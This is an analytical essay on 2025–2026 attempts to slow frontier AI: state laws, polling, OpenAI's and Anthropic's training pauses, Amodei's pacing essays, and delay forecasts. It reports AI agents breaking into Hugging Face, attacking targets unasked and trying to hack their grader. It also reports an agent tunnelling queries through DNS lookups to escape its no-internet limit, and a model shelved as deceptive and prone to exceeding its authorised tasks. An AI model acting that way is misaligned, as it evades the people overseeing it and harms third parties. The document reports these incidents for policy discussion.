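On 1 July 2025, after a compromise had collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since Cruz had championed the moratorium and still voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But it failed even though leaders of both parties had warned about falling behind China. Governors and state legislators of both parties had objected that it would stop them from protecting children and consumers. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. President Trump then directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

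State legislators have kept regulating AI despite hearing that regulation would give China the lead. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

None of these laws limits how fast a company can make its models more capable. One possible explanation is that legislators had accepted that AI was coming and were arguing only about the terms, which would make the prophecy self-fulfilling. They also had other reasons not to go further, since the industry brings in tax revenue and jobs, and a single state can't do much about a model that a company trains elsewhere. The laws would probably look much the same whichever explanation is right.

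The public has not been persuaded to welcome the pace of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that three-quarters of the 2,000 adults surveyed wanted strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns for such regulation and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the AP-NORC figure is more reliable.

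Industry leaders have claimed for years that AI is inevitable, and these figures suggest that such claims don't reliably make people like it. The figures fit better with reactance, in which people resist a change that is likely but not yet certain. They don't rule out resignation, since someone can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and still believe that nobody will slow it down. A more useful poll would ask people whether they think governments could slow AI, and whether they have ever asked a politician to try.

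## The attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their own work, although no law required them to. In January Amodei had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable", arguing mainly that rivals and hostile states would carry on. The two companies' slowdowns are the nearest thing to a test of that claim, but a limited one, because the delays were short and Anthropic's had not ended by early December.

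### OpenAI's summer pause

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its training of frontier models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentioned the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical.

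OpenAI paused in August without waiting for its rivals to agree. But a model that breaks into other companies' computers could also expose its maker to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so a company can have selfish reasons to stop even if its rivals carry on. The pause is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't force a company to keep training whatever happens, but weaker evidence that a company would let rivals get ahead for the public's sake.

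Many people inside the companies wanted to go further. More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that began among staff at the leading laboratories. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei among them, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". The signers treated this lack as a problem for somebody to solve. Mowshowitz had asked for something close to that in January, when Amodei treated a similar lack of enforcement as a reason to give up on a halt.

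By early September, Altman had also talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

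His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less.
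3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped pacing would allow an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He said pacing doesn't mean halting training.

He also said he had not supported the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This matters for the charge of self-fulfilment because, if Amodei is remembering correctly, he rejected the 2023 pause as useless and might have done so even if he had believed that every company would comply. In January 2026, by contrast, he argued mainly from competition.

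The essay also suggests that the danger changed more than his view of his competitors did. A greater chance of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as in Grace's examples. A chief executive could therefore move from "we can't slow down" to "we should slow down together" without having been wrong the first time.

### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei published at 10 a.m. in New York, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when others responded. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owned xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares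 to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He accepted that pacing would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

If these companies were in an assurance game, such statements could be useful in themselves. Each leader learned that the other three said they would prefer a slower race, which should have made the others seem less likely to insist on racing. But agreeing on social media required no sacrifice, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it was about to slow down. Berkowitz pointed out that the four had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Four days later ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

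David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they govern) or an election stunt. The challenge was fair for anything a company could do alone. It was less fair for Amodei's second step, which requires an agreement between companies that might be illegal to make.

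Sacks and others also objected that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei had partly accepted this. He wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, would limit how much democracies could slow down, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies went past that limit.

In China, the journalist Luo Yidan wrote in a Beijing News commentary, *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), that the accidents were real and the warnings were sincere, but that the companies calling for a slowdown were the ones moving fastest. Luo wanted any warning to lead to rules that treat everyone alike. One newspaper commentary doesn't establish what the Chinese government thought, but it suggests that some people in China would see a slowdown designed by the leading American companies as a way to preserve their lead.

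### A shelved model, an accord and a hotline

OpenAI soon had to stop again. On 20 September an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a piece of writing and had no permission to use the live internet. According to Luo, the agent found it could hide questions in requests to the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and a public chatbot answered them. The agent tested the method by asking for the capital of France. OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes, but the training run didn't shut down automatically as planned, and staff took two and a half hours to stop it by hand. On 26 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and some other uses of its newest model.

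Two days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter article, called this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour.

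OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product while its competitors were selling theirs. This is stronger evidence than any of the statements of 12 September. However, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*, so judging by release dates, the decision delayed the company by weeks.

On 29 September, industry leaders went to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry for policing itself, and promised the same day not to "stifle"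 the technology. Sacks welcomed the accord as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord adopts something like Amodei's first step but omits the speed limits in his second. Outside evaluators could still help with a later slowdown, because a company that doubts its rivals' promises needs somebody to check them. But *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already challenged Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. The accord was voluntary, so an evaluator who found a broken promise could do little more than embarrass the company.

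The United States and China also took a small step towards coordination. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. In a footnote to his next essay, Amodei applauded both the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, and might stop an accident from looking like an attack. But it doesn't limit what either country builds or help either check whether the other has slowed down.

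### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said that the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed accidents.

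Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic would extend the model's delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, which had delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

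Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, submit models to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to observe a waiting period like Anthropic's, but lasting 60 to 90 days at first.

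Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. The OpenAI essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore remarks that Altman is in a good position to act on his own concern.

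### What Amodei changed his mind about

By the end of November Amodei had dropped his January conclusion about slowing, but not most of the premises behind it.

| Premise in January | Position by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI is so simple to make that somebody will make it | Apparently unchanged; he writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build it |
| If one company holds back, rivals will get there nearly as fast | He still puts the leading American companies a few months apart at most, but now stresses that each one's conduct changes what the others do |
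| Authoritarian states will carry on | Kept, as the limit on how far democracies can slow |
| Nobody can enforce a halt on those states | Softened; he wants the United States to seek coordination with China but warns that checking compliance is hard |

He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The change is also smaller than it looks, because in January he had already allowed for "a slight moderation". The new development is that Anthropic slowed part of its work before any law required it to, while its rivals were free to continue.

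The second row of the table matters most for the replacement argument, because Amodei describes how one company can change its rivals' plans. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and he calls the result a race to the top. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". A company that can push its rivals towards both safer practices and faster development can't also say that its own choices make hardly any difference.

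Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against Amodei. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which pushes other companies to compete in both. Amodei admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in speeding up the field to spread them.

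A commenter called RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic beneath StanislavKrym's post. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and only 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic stays in the race with an even chance of being first, the overall chance is 70%, compared with 60% if it stops alone. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both the 80% and the 60% by ten points, the overall chance falls back to 60% and staying has no benefit. The disagreement with Mowshowitz therefore depends heavily on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured.

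Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This fits badly with the replacement argument. He must think that stopping would matter even if rivals were ready to continue, either for its effect on others or because he would refuse on principle to take part.

### How much slower AI became

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the course of AI, has the pretraining delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group's forecasters think this is slightly too low. On those figures, each day that Anthropic delays the training run postpones dangerous capabilities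 by one to two hours.

The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its other research. While the run is on hold, researchers can keep improving their methods, so they will have better ones when it starts. The same group expects waiting periods to have a much larger effect.

| Rule | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
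| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period applies to each new model in turn. It also acts directly on the process that worries Amodei, since the newest AI can't immediately help build the next one. The figures in the second row are medians from very wide ranges, and are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

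Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor, starting six weeks late could use up nearly half of its lead in releasing new products. A forecast of when AI will become dangerous depends instead on the whole field's progress, and Anthropic's research continued during the delay. But if the delay barely slowed Anthropic's progress, it can't have reduced the company's technical lead much either. If the delay was a real sacrifice, the forecasters' model probably underestimates its effect.

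The figure of 2 to 3 days also covers only the pretraining delay. Moving senior researchers away from capabilities work could slow Anthropic for longer, depending on how hard they are to replace and how much of their old work AI now does.

### Whether rivals matched the delay

As of 5 December, no rival is known to have delayed a training run in response to Anthropic's announcement. This means little, because the announcement was only five days old. Anthropic had also decided on the delay before announcing it, so for part of November its competitors may not have known there was a delay to match.

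OpenAI had already paused in September. According to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the company said on 30 November that the pause had hurt its competitive position. RogerDearnaley estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic chose to slow. If so, both companies lost a few weeks that autumn, but at different times and not by agreement.

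Google DeepMind provides some evidence in the other direction. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, the company credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in building AI, the process Amodei wanted to limit. But Google had already made those gains, so they don't show that it used Anthropic's delay to gain ground. Better evidence would be a competitor bringing forward a training run, or hiring people and buying computing power that Anthropic had left unused.

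Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay was real. One of StanislavKrym's commenters wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case it gave up very little. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle settle the question. A public report from them would be better evidence than either commenter's guess.

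The events of the autumn are therefore good evidence against the strongest version of the January claim. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and abandoned a release, and Anthropic held back a training run although no accident had forced it to. Both companies remained competitive. But a company might be able to withstand a delay of six weeks and not one of a year, so people who believe that competition prevents any serious slowdown can reasonably say that nobody has tried one.

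### Whether the companies were serving themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the critic Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. He holds that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws shape which uses of a technology make money. But he doesn't trust the companies to restrain themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. In his shorter article, he adds that Amodei was very worried but still unwilling to delay the sale.

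The sale went ahead, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that Amodei's second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic joined the stock market. The companies also had a political reason to call for restraint. In September, members of Congress were pressing to act on AI before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The leading companies would also benefit from a slowdown that kept every company in its present position.

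Some of what they did doesn't fit this explanation well. A company seeking rules to protect itself would probably welcome a federal law that overrode stricter state laws, but Amodei argues that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety law. Anthropic announced its delay after the elections, which counts against Sacks's suspicion of an election stunt. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public, although Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

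The companies' motives are probably mixed, but this matters less when they delay a training run than when they propose a law. A six-week delay postpones the run by the same amount whatever the reason, while a company that helps to write a law can choose tests that it already passes.

### The cost of going slower, and who would have to agree

Slowing AI also postpones any good it would do. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay of two or three days does little harm of this kind, but a delay of several years could do great harm.

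Suppose that AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year and that a slowdown would postpone this by five years. An additional 100 million people would die, or about 1.25% of those now alive. If only people now alive count, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks the delay would reduce that chance from 20% to 18% should therefore accept it, while someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject the delay even if it would eliminate the risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people who agree about AI's benefits can completely disagree about whether to slow it down.

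A delay as short as Anthropic's carries little risk of handing the lead to China. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if a six-week delay set progress back by six weeks, that would be about 12% to 23% of such a lead. By the rule in his September essay, American companies could together slow down by several months before Chinese projects pulled ahead. Fear of China therefore can't explain why the delay was only six weeks. Competition among the American companies explains it better, and a law could address that competition without China's consent. Mowshowitz adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and supports three bills that Amodei recommends for doing so.

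China is the main obstacle for anyone who thinks much more time is necessary. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He reads Amodei as expecting that a slowdown by one country could be enough. Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. Under his plan, if that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

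Lifland would stop first in the hope of getting an agreement, whereas Amodei would keep building while governments look for one. Stopping first could lose the United States some of its lead, and Beijing might ignore the signal. The risk would be much smaller if, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, China has no national project to build superintelligence first. Amodei's approach keeps the lead, but gives China little reason to believe that the United States would ever give it up.
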